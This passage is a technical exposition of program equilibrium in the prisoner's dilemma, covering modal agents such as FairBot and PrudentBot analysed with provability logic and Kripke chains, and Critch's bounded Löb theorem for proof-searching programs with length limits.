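Without the boxes, the rules might not determine a single outcome. A program that makes the same move as its opponent has the formula p. If it plays its copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If it plays a program that always does the opposite of its opponent, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. Barasz and colleagues found this problem in a 2011 proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, in which strategies depend directly on each other's outputs. In many interesting cases, the proposal gives several solutions or none.

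Two theorems about GL solve this when p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes. By the *fixed-point theorem*, GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ) for some formula ψ that does not contain p. By the *uniqueness theorem*, any two such formulas are provably equivalent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a version of the fixed-point theorem, with uniqueness, that the proof checker Lean has verified.

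When a program of rank 0 plays its own copy, both moves are the same sentence, so there is a single equation to solve. These are the solutions for the four simplest rules with one box:

| The program cooperates | Equation | Solution | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| if PA proves that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | p ↔ □p | ⊤ | C |
| unless PA proves that the opponent defects (CUPOD with an unlimited search) | p ↔ ¬□¬p | ⊥ | D |
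| unless PA proves that the opponent cooperates | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | C |
| if PA proves that the opponent defects | p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | D |

The equation p ↔ ¬□p defines Gödel's sentence. Its solution shows that any sentence we construct to satisfy the equation is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

We substitute one rule into the other when the two programs are different. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". PrudentBot's rule also refers to the match between FairBot and DefectBot, so we solve it first. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥. PrudentBot's test in PA+1 therefore becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true, and its rule reduces to A ↔ □B. Substituting FairBot's rule, B ↔ □A, gives A ↔ □□A. The solution is ⊤, so both programs cooperate.

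The same procedure works for any two modal agents, because the matches we have to solve first always involve an agent of lower rank. It produces a formula without variables. PA proves that the program's actual move satisfies the same equation as this formula, so by uniqueness PA proves that the two are equivalent. The outcome therefore depends only on the two programs' formulas.

### The chain of worlds

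To find a solution we can use a simple version of *Kripke semantics*, a method for interpreting modal logic with a collection of imagined situations called worlds. Here the worlds form a chain, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each formula without variables is true or false at each world. The connectives work as usual within a world, and the box follows one rule:

□A is true at world n if A is true at every world below n.

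Every boxed formula is true at world 0, even □⊥, because there are no worlds below it. World 0 represents the situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. In general, PA+n is the first inconsistent system at world n.

Löb's axiom holds at every world by induction. Suppose □A → A is true at every world below n. At world 0, □A is automatically true, so A is true. This makes □A true at world 1, so A is true there too, and so on up to world n − 1. Therefore □A is true at n.

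A similar induction shows that solutions are unique. Two solutions of p ↔ φ(p) must agree at world 0, because every box is true there. If they agree at all worlds below n, each box has the same value at n for both, so they agree at n too. If p occurred outside a box in φ(p), its value at n could depend on itself and the argument would fail.

A boxed formula can change its value only once, from true to false, because if A fails at some world, □A is false at every world above it. The moves of modal agents consist of boxed formulas joined by connectives, so each move eventually settles on one value. Assuming PA is sound, this is the move the program really makes. GL and PA each prove a formula without variables exactly when it is true at every world, so □A is true at every world if PA proves A, and false from some world onward if PA doesn't.

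### Three matches

The table shows the values for FairBot against its copy, FairBot against DefectBot, and PrudentBot against CooperateBot.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot's move against its copy | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot's move against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
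| CooperateBot's move against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| ¬□⊥ → [CooperateBot(DefectBot) = D] | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬□⊥ → [CooperateBot(DefectBot) = D]) | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

When FairBot plays its copy, both cooperate at world 0 because every search counts as successful there. At world 1, each copy's search succeeds because the other cooperated at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later world.

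**FairBot against DefectBot.** FairBot cooperates at world 0, because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates. It defects at world 1 and at all worlds above it, because DefectBot defects at world 0.

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's search for a proof that its opponent cooperates succeeds at every world. Its other test is whether PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot never defects, so the implication in the table is true only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. The boxed implication is true at world 0 because there are no worlds below it, and at world 1 because the implication holds at world 0. It is false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore cooperates only at worlds 0 and 1, which means it defects in the actual match.

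The table also shows which system can prove each move. PA+n proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula is true at world n and every world above it. This agrees with the earlier results, such as PA+2 being needed to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for every pair of the programs they define, some PA+n proves the outcome of the match. Since all moves eventually settle, this is true of any two modal agents.

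The calculation can stop once no box changes from one world to the next, because nothing will change after that. This is because the boxes at one world determine all the moves there, and the boxes and moves together determine the boxes at the next world. Each box can change only once, so with b different boxed formulas, everything is constant from world b at the latest.

### Checking the results by computer

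Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that calculates matches with these methods, and it confirmed the paper's results. In the forum post announcing the paper, LaVictoire wrote that the same tools made general theorems about modal agents much easier to prove. Critch and colleagues describe the program as efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of agents. The program doesn't calculate proof lengths, and they list extending it to do so as an open problem.

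A mistake in the Haskell program could produce a wrong answer without anyone noticing. Lean is a stronger check because it accepts a theorem only after verifying every step of its proof. In 2026, A. M. Berns published a Lean library called *Formalized agent foundations*, whose ModalAgents part covers the agents of the 2014 paper. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* calls the library the closest earlier work, but notes that it has no proof lengths and no evaluator for running programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* instead formalizes nine programs, with manually written proofs of how they play each other when their searches have a limit.

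### Modal agents respond only to behaviour

Two programs Y and Z are *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent X makes the same move against any two such programs. X's move against Y depends on a formula about Y's moves against X and some simpler agents. PA proves that Z makes the same moves against these opponents, so it also proves that any claim about Y's moves is provable exactly when the same claim about Z's moves is provable. We can therefore replace Y with Z throughout the formula, even inside the boxes, without changing X's move.

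CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. Suppose we add a comment to a copy of CliqueBot, but the copy still checks for the original's text. PA can prove that the copy makes the same move as the original against every opponent, yet CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the copy.

### The limits of rank 0

PrudentBot has to refer to another agent, in this case DefectBot, because a modal agent can't get PrudentBot's results by considering only its own match. Barasz and colleagues proved that no modal agent of rank 0 can both defect against CooperateBot and achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

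Let φ be the formula of a rank-0 agent X, and suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA has such a proof.
2. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. X's move against FairBot is φ([FairBot(X) = C]). PA proves the sentence inside the brackets, so it proves that this move is equivalent to φ(⊤).
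4. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X's move against CooperateBot is also equivalent to φ(⊤).
5. X therefore makes the same move against both, and cooperates with CooperateBot.

A rank-0 agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's move against it. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with such an agent, the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. PrudentBot can distinguish them because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and FairBot defects against it.

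The theorem holds only if the cooperation is mutual. The program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates has rank 0, and it defects against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, it defects at worlds 0 and 1 and cooperates from world 2 on, but FairBot defects from world 1 on. In the actual match, the program therefore cooperates while FairBot defects, and the program gets a payoff of 0.

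A rank-0 agent can also cooperate with its own copy while exploiting CooperateBot. For example, consider a program that cooperates exactly when PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates and PA doesn't prove this. It defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Two copies of the program defect at world 0 and cooperate at every later world, so PA+1 proves that they cooperate and PA can't. The program is unexploitable if PA+1 is sound, but it doesn't cooperate with FairBot. *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post, proposes a design that also uses a weaker and a stronger proof system and refers only to the match it is in. Its author believes that the design defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its copy and with some FairBots. If it is a modal agent of rank 0, the theorem implies that the ordinary FairBot isn't one of them.

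*Is there only one FairBot* asks how many rank-0 agents are both unexploitable and willing to cooperate with their copies. A commenter worked out an informal answer with the help of Claude, an AI model. If the formula has no boxes inside other boxes, an unexploitable agent must have one of four formulas, up to equivalence: ⊥, □⊥, □p ∧ ¬□⊥ or □p. If PA is consistent, it proves that the opponent cooperates, proves that it defects, or proves neither. An unexploitable agent can cooperate only in the first case, since an opponent whose move PA can't settle might defect. The remaining choices are whether to cooperate in that case and whether to cooperate if PA is inconsistent, which gives the four formulas. Only □p, which is FairBot's formula, leads two copies to cooperate.

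Nested boxes allow more possibilities, such as the commenter's example □□p, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, but PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot, defects against it. Against DefectBot, this program cooperates at worlds 0 and 1, so proving that it defects takes PA+2. PrudentBot searches for that proof only in PA+1, so it doesn't find one and defects.

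### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues found that the difficulty remains when only modal agents are allowed, and they use three programs to show why.

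**TrollBot** cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 2. A program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects gets 3 against TrollBot, because it cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, and it then defects against TrollBot. However, it gets 0 against DefectBot.

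We can construct a similar opponent whenever two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W. For a large enough n, PA+n proves what each of them does against W. An agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent makes X's move against W cooperates with X and defects against Y. Swapping X and Y gives an agent that does the reverse. So no modal agent does at least as well as all the others against every modal opponent. A useful definition of "best" would have to allow for opponents that punish a program for what it does in other matches. Barasz and colleagues compare this result with earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and by Canning about games between Turing machines.

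JustBot cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two make the same move against every opponent. But their source code differs, and an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot. PA proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, the opponent defects, and JustBot gets 0. The opponent isn't a modal agent, because it distinguishes two behaviourally equivalent programs, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. Results against modal agents alone therefore give no reason to prefer FairBot to JustBot, even though only JustBot is exploitable.

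**WaitFairBot** is a family of programs, one for each number K. Write W for the program with number K, and □ᴷ for K boxes in a row. Its rule is

[W(X) = C] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(W) = C]).

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with W once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it "ballooned this section out of proportion", and only sketched it in a footnote. There is a short argument using the chain of worlds. The first part of the rule is false at worlds 0 to K, so W defects against everyone there. Above world K, W cooperates with X only if X cooperates at world K and at every later world below the current one. X's move at world K depends only on the worlds below it, where W behaves exactly like DefectBot, so X makes the same move against W at world K as it would against DefectBot. If X defects against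 DefectBot from world n on, and K is at least n, then X defects against W at world K, and W therefore defects against X at every world.

A stronger proof system lets FairBot cooperate with more members of the family, but never with all of them. A FairBot that searches in PA+m achieves mutual cooperation with W exactly when K is less than m. W can't even cooperate with its own copy, because each copy cooperates only if the other cooperates at world K, and both defect there. With K = 0, W's formula is □p ∧ ¬□⊥, one of the four unexploitable formulas without nested boxes.

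None of this rules out a sensible definition of "best", and Barasz and colleagues list the question as open. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents it should expect to meet, since a TrollBot or JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal version of that argument. They also suggest allowing agents to make claims about all programs. One such agent would cooperate with an opponent if some formal system proved both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent is unexploitable, given the consistency of another system. GL can't express this rule, because it has no way to say "for every program".

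*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to games in which players have different or larger sets of moves. In these games, an agent must also know which position it is playing. One commenter praised the work but doubted it was worth developing further, and thought logical inductors were a better tool for studying decisions. Logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

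## Proof search with a length limit

The modal agents of the previous section depend on proofs of every length, so they can't run on a computer. FairBot with a proof budget of k stops once it has tried every text of up to k characters:

```
FairBotₖ(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters, in order of length:
        if the text is a proof of [opponent(FairBotₖ) = C] then return C
    return D
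```

Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k). Its rule is FairBot's rule with a bounded box, [FairBotₖ(X) = C] ↔ □ₖ[X(FairBotₖ) = C], where □ₖp is the sentence that p has a proof of at most k characters. Critch counts characters rather than lines because a three-line proof can have a first line too long for any computer to store.

A proof ends with the sentence it proves, so a budget of 10 characters is too small for any proof about what an opponent does. FairBot₁₀ therefore defects against everyone, even CooperateBot. CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit into 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

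It is harder to work out what FairBotₖ does against its own copy. The proof that two unlimited FairBots cooperate is finite, but choosing a k larger than that proof isn't enough, because the bounded programs need a proof about themselves, and their code contains k. Let p(k) be the sentence [FairBotₖ(FairBotₖ) = C]. Raising k to make room for a proof of p(k) also changes the sentence that needs a proof. Nor can the budget be slightly too small for an existing proof of p(k). If FairBotₖ defects against its copy, the formal system can verify the finished computation, so a consistent system has no proof of p(k) of any length.

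### Why Löb's proof does not carry over

The proof of Löb's theorem combines and checks other proofs, and both operations produce longer proofs. By D2, a proof of A → B and a proof of A yield a proof of B. If those two proofs have a and b characters, the new proof has a + b characters plus a constant for the extra step. By D3, if A has a proof, then the statement "A has a proof" also has a proof. This second proof has to check each line of the first, so it is normally longer.

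In the unlimited case, these steps lead from □ψ to □p, and FairBot's code then leads from □p to p. If we replace every □ with □ₖ, the same steps turn a proof of ψ with at most k characters into a proof of p with more than k characters. FairBotₖ doesn't search for proofs that long. Its code guarantees only □ₖp → p, so the argument stops before it reaches p.

Critch addresses this by giving ψ a much smaller budget than p. The proof of p can then be many times longer than the proof of ψ and still fit within its budget.

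### What the formal system needs

The theorem applies to any formal system S that can express computable functions, as PA can, and that keeps certain proofs short. One requirement is about how S writes numbers. PA's own notation writes k as a zero with k successor symbols in front of it, so a proof that merely mentioned k would already exceed a budget of k characters. S must therefore use something like binary notation, in which k takes about log k digits. (Logarithms here are to base 2. A million takes 20 digits.)

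S also allows abbreviations within a proof, so a long numeral or formula has to appear in full only once. Critch assumes this because real proof software uses abbreviations to save memory and because they make proof lengths easier to estimate.

These conventions allow short proofs that apply a general theorem to a particular number. If S proves a statement about all numbers k in N characters, it can prove the statement for any particular k in at most 2N + log k + C characters, where C is a constant. N does not depend on k, so for large k the proof is much shorter than a length limit of k characters.

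The *proof expansion function* E measures the cost of checking. It is a computable function large enough that, for every sentence A and every n, S proves

□ₙA → □ₑ□ₙA, where e = E(n).

If A has a proof of at most n characters, S can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists. Critch expects E to be linear for realistic systems, because checking a step mostly means comparing strings. Critch and colleagues assume this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* instead proves a bound for one system without using abbreviations. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, and its proof takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean code.

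### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Critch proved the following theorem in 2016 and published a version of it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Let p(k) be a formula with a blank for a number k, and let f be a computable function that outgrows E(C log k) for every constant C. One function outgrows another if it eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of the other. Write t for the budget f(k).

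If S proves that □ₜp(k) → p(k) for all k, then for some number k̂, S proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

The theorem is called parametric because its formula has a blank for the number k. S proves one general statement about all budgets, and the proof for a particular budget is only about log k longer. The assumption only needs to hold for all k above some starting point.

To apply the theorem to FairBotₖ and its copy, let p(k) again be the sentence that they cooperate, and let f(k) = k. S can prove from the code that □ₖp(k) → p(k), since a proof of p(k) within the length limit makes each program cooperate. The condition on f holds if E is a polynomial of any degree, because k outgrows every power of log k, but it fails if E is exponential.

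So S proves that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold. The general proof has a fixed length, so the proof for a particular k is about log k characters long, plus a constant. Once k is large enough, this proof fits within the budget, both searches find it or a shorter one, and both programs cooperate. We can therefore conclude that they cooperate without having to trust S.

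### The proof and its budgets

The proof needs a second function g that outgrows log k but is small enough that f outgrows E(g(k)). The condition on f allows such a function. For example, if f(k) = k and E is linear, g(k) = √k works. The symbol s denotes g(k), the small budget for ψ. O(log k) stands for a quantity that is at most some fixed multiple of log k, and the multiple may differ between uses.

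S proves every line of the table once k is large enough. The table leaves out one auxiliary function from Critch's version.

| Line | Sentence | Length of the inner proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)) | | diagonal lemma, with a blank for k |
| 2 | □ₐ(ψ(k) → (□ₛψ(k) → p(k))) | a = O(log k) | line 1 applied to one k |
| 3 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ(□ₛψ(k) → p(k)) | m = s + O(log k) | D2 and line 2 |
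| 4 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₑ□ₛψ(k) | e = E(s) | D3 |
| 5 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₙp(k) | n = s + E(s) + O(log k) | D2 and lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₜp(k) | t = f(k) | n is at most t |
| 7 | □ₛψ(k) → p(k) | | line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | ψ(k) | | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ₛψ(k) | O(log k), at most s | line 8 applied to one k |
| 10 | p(k) | | lines 7 and 9 |

Up to line 5, we assume that ψ(k) has a proof of at most s characters. Combining that proof with the definition of ψ takes s + O(log k) characters, and checking it takes E(s). Together, these steps give a proof of p(k) of length s + E(s) + O(log k). At line 6, this length must be within the limit f(k), which it is for large k because f grows faster than E(g(k)).

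Line 8 completes a general proof of ψ(k) for all large k. The general proof has fixed length, so the proof for a particular k has length O(log k). Line 9 requires this length to fit within the smaller limit s, which it does for large k because g grows faster than log k. The hypothetical proof of ψ(k) at the start of the argument therefore exists.

A larger s makes line 9 easier to satisfy and line 6 harder. If f grew too slowly, no s could satisfy both.

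### An example with made-up numbers

The following constants are invented to show how the length limits work, and don't come from a real formal system. Suppose that applying a general theorem to a particular k always takes 100 log k characters, and that writing out the check of an n-character proof takes E(n) = 10n characters. Let f(k) = k.

Line 9 requires s to be at least 100 log k, so we set s to 100 log k. The proof of p(k) at line 5 then uses 100 log k characters for the proof of ψ, 1,000 log k for checking it, and 100 log k for the definition of ψ. The total, 1,200 log k, must be at most k.

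| Budget k | Characters for ψ | Characters for p(k) | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 997 | 11,959 | no |
| 10,000 | 1,329 | 15,945 | no |
| 100,000 | 1,661 | 19,932 | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,993 | 23,918 | yes |

Each row has ten times the budget of the row above, but the proof is only about 4,000 characters longer. The proof length and the budget are equal at about 16,850 characters.

With a budget of 10,000, the argument doesn't get past line 5. It produces a 15,945-character proof of p(k) only if ψ(k) has a short proof. Showing that ψ(k) has one requires line 7, which in turn requires the programs to cooperate when p(k) has a proof. A proof of 15,945 characters exceeds their budget, so it wouldn't make them cooperate. If no shorter argument is available, both programs defect, and S has no proof of p(k) of any length.

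Real thresholds could be far higher. With the polynomial of degree 16, line 6 requires k to be at least the sixteenth power of log k, even if every constant is 1. For budgets above 2, that is false until k reaches about 10³². The bound may be much larger than necessary, so cooperation could begin earlier, but the argument does not guarantee it below that point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that a threshold exists for its system without calculating it.

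### Different programs with different budgets

Suppose FairBotₘ plays FairBotₙ, and n is so large that its binary numeral has more than m digits. FairBotₘ needs a proof about a program whose code contains n, but the sentence it has to prove is already longer than m characters. Critch therefore raises a program's length limit from k to k + G(L), where L is the length of its opponent's code and G is an increasing function.

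He calls a program Aₖ *G-fair* if S proves that Aₖ cooperates with its opponent X whenever [X(Aₖ) = C] has a proof of at most k + G(L) characters. FairBot with the larger budget is G-fair. So is any other program that provably cooperates when it finds such a proof, whatever language it is written in and whatever else it does.

The theorem on G-fair programs assumes that k grows faster than E(C log k) for every constant C. It also requires G(L) > 6f(2ᴸ) for every L, where f is a function that grows faster than every E(C log k) but more slowly than k. Under these conditions, for any two G-fair programs Aₖ and Bₖ, there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever the budgets m and n are both greater than r, however far apart they are.

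Critch proves this by applying the bounded Löb theorem to a single sentence about all the matches. Let p(k) be "for all m and n greater than k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Applying it first to a particular m and then to a particular n gives a proof that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate, with at most 4f(k) + 2 log m + log n characters plus a constant.
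2. Bₙ searches through proofs of up to n characters plus its allowance for Aₘ's code. That code contains m, so it has more than log m characters, and the allowance is more than 6f(m).
3. For large m and n, the allowance covers 4f(k) + 2 log m, and n covers log n and the constant. Bₙ therefore finds the proof and cooperates.
4. The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows that Aₘ cooperates.
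5. So if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, p(k) is true. S can verify this for all large k, and the bounded Löb theorem gives p(k).

The allowance needed for this generality depends heavily on f. With f(k) = √k, an opponent with 1,000 characters of code requires an allowance of more than 10¹⁵¹ characters. If E is linear, we can choose f(k) = (log k)² instead, and the allowance only has to exceed 6L², which is six million characters for the same opponent.

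A proof of limited length must also be able to show that the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC won't cooperate with a program written in "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse efficiently, even if that program would have cooperated.

### CUPOD and the effect of a larger budget

Two copies of CUPODₖ, the mirror image of FairBotₖ, defect against each other once k is large enough, also by the bounded Löb theorem. If p(k) is the sentence that CUPODₖ defects against its copy, S again proves □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the theorem applies with f(k) = k.

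Increasing the budget from tiny to very large therefore raises the payoff for two copies of FairBotₖ from 1 each to 2 each, but lowers it for two copies of CUPODₖ from 2 each to 1 each. With a tiny budget, neither program finds a proof, so FairBotₖ defects and CUPODₖ cooperates.

Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD to find mutual cooperation easier, because it seems nicer. If S is sound, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, whereas FairBot never cooperates with a defector. But being nice to opponents in this sense doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling proof of defection. (The theorem doesn't decide what happens when FairBotₖ plays CUPODₖ, because there one program's move depends on the failure of the other's search.)

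### Searching for a conditional

FairBotₖ requires a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that accepts a proof of something weaker. They call it CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCICₖ(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters, in order of length:
        if the text is a proof of
           [CIMCICₖ(opponent) = C] → [opponent(CIMCICₖ) = C] then return C
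    return D
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable if S is sound. It cooperates only when it finds a proof in S that its cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation. Since S is sound, that implication is true, so the opponent cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate for large k, although they might seem stuck, each cooperating only if the other does. Let p(k) be the sentence that both cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters, adding a constant number of characters c turns it into a proof of the conditional each program searches for. When k ≥ 2c, the longer proof fits within the limit of k characters, so both programs find it and cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2 (rounded down) then implies that p(k) is true for all large k. The same calculation shows that CIMCICₖ and FairBotₖ cooperate with each other.

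Without a length limit, CIMCIC would be equivalent to FairBot. Let A be the sentence that CIMCIC cooperates and B the sentence that its opponent does. CIMCIC's rule is then A ↔ □(A → B), which D2 and D3 reduce to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B, as with Payor's two-player variant. With a limit, the step that uses D3 lengthens the proof, so CIMCICₖ may find a proof of A → B within a limit that is too small for FairBotₖ to find a proof of B.

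A similar program called DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent", fails because a conditional is also true whenever its first half is false. Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* refutes this and proves that, against any given program, DIMCID defects once its budget is large enough. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then its cooperation implies anything, including that the opponent defects. DIMCID can prove this conditional in a few more lines, and it defects when it finds that proof. So a short proof of its defection would make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it does, whatever the opponent does.

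CIMCIC avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also yield a proof of its conditional, which would make it cooperate. A consistent system therefore contains no short proof that CIMCIC defects.

The programs can also use random numbers. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. When two copies play each other, finding a proof that both cooperate with probability at least q would make them do so. As a result, for large k each cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random numbers are independent. For q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

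### The cost of the search

The theorem limits the length of the proof, but a program still has to find it. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every combination of 100 printable characters, so a budget of k characters means about 100ᵏ texts. In the made-up example, a program could have to try about 10³⁹⁸⁶⁴ texts to find a proof of 19,932 characters.

Slepnev ran into the same problem in 2010. In the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, he guessed that the proof in his version would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. One commenter called it "a nice result" but doubted that it would ever be practically relevant. The commenter roughly estimated that a home computer could handle a length of about 50 and a worldwide computing project about 100, while a computer the size of the universe, performing one operation per bit every Planck time (about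 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), might handle 500.

These figures assume that the program tries texts blindly. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the first text both programs try is the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. But the details of that proof depend on each program's code, so a ready-made proof works only for programs that follow an agreed standard. To cooperate with a wider range of programs, they would need to search more flexibly, with the heuristics that existing proof software uses. Slepnev noted that an opponent would only have to prove that such heuristics either lead to cooperation or give way to the full search, not that they are effective.

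Heuristics shorten only the searches that succeed. Before FairBotₖ can defect against DefectBot, it has to try all of the roughly 100ᵏ texts, and Slepnev agreed that there was no shortcut. If FairBotₖ instead defected as soon as it found a proof that the opponent defects, S couldn't prove directly from the code that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. The unlimited FairBot that let a shorter proof of defection take priority has the same problem.

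A practical program might replace the full search with heuristics and defect if they found no proof. The theorem would then apply only if S could prove that the heuristics find the required proof whenever a short enough one exists. Critch and colleagues leave open the problem of building a DUPOC with heuristic search in a proof-checking language such as Coq. They conjecture that two copies could run on an ordinary computer and halt with mutual cooperation, and they ask how much the two programs' code could differ before this stopped working. Simulating the opponent can take much less computation than searching for proofs, but it needs a different way to end the regress.

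## When one program must prove that another's search fails

Löb's theorem explains how DUPOC (defect unless proof of cooperation) and CUPOD (cooperate unless proof of defection) each play against their own copies, but it doesn't determine the outcome when they play each other. CUPOD cooperates only when its search for a proof of defection fails, so DUPOC would need to prove that CUPOD's search fails before it could cooperate.

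If proofs can be any length, we can find the outcome using the chain of worlds. Let A be "DUPOC cooperates with CUPOD" and B be "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC". The rules are A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □B | true | false | false |
| DUPOC's move | C | D | D |
| □¬A | true | false | false |
| CUPOD's move | D | C | C |

At world 0 every box is true, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. At world 1, □B is false because CUPOD defected at world 0, and □¬A is false because DUPOC cooperated there. Both boxes stay false at every later world, since world 0 lies below all of them. In the actual match DUPOC therefore defects and its owner gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and its owner gets 0. To act otherwise, each program would have needed a proof that the other's search fails, and if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence has no proof.

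A length limit removes that obstacle. A formal system can prove that a search through all texts of at most k characters fails, simply by going through them. DUPOCₖ might therefore find a proof that CUPODₖ's search fails, if that proof is short enough. There are four combinations to consider:

| DUPOCₖ's search | CUPODₖ's search | DUPOCₖ | CUPODₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | D | C |
| succeeds | fails | C | C |
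| fails | succeeds | D | D |
| succeeds | succeeds | C | D |

The last row is impossible in a sound system, because each program would have proved something false about the other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the first row is correct for large k, but they couldn't rule out the two middle rows, and they listed the match third among their ten open problems. An argument from symmetry, which they considered, doesn't settle the match. CUPOD is DUPOC with C and D exchanged, which suggests that the two programs ought to make opposite moves, but the exchange changes only the programs' own code. The proof checker that both programs call still treats C and D as different letters.

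### Exchanging C and D throughout a proof

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* solves the problem for a particular formal system, which it calls S, by making the exchange valid inside proofs as well. From here on, S means this system. It adds to PA a constant for each move, c for cooperation and d for defection, and this axiom:

(c = 0 ∧ d = 1) ∨ (c = 1 ∧ d = 0).

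S also has a copy of this axiom with c and d swapped. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

If we exchange c and d on every line of any proof in S, we get a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly as many symbols. The logical steps remain valid because no rule of logic depends on which constant appears. The axioms of PA don't contain the constants, so they stay the same. The extra axiom becomes its second copy, which is also an axiom. If the second copy were not an axiom, the new proof would need a few more steps to derive it.

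The exchange must also turn a sentence about DUPOC into one about CUPOD, and it does because the names of programs in S contain the constants c and d. Each name consists of the smaller of the code numbers of the program and its mirror image, and an instruction for where to put c and d. Exchanging c and d in DUPOC's name therefore gives CUPOD's name.

The match now takes two steps:

1. DUPOCₖ searches for a proof of "CUPODₖ cooperates with DUPOCₖ". The exchange turns this sentence into "DUPOCₖ defects against CUPODₖ", which is what CUPODₖ tries to prove. The two sentences have proofs of the same lengths, so both searches succeed or both fail.
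2. If both succeeded, DUPOCₖ would cooperate while CUPODₖ defected. DUPOC is unexploitable, so both searches fail, and each program makes its default move.

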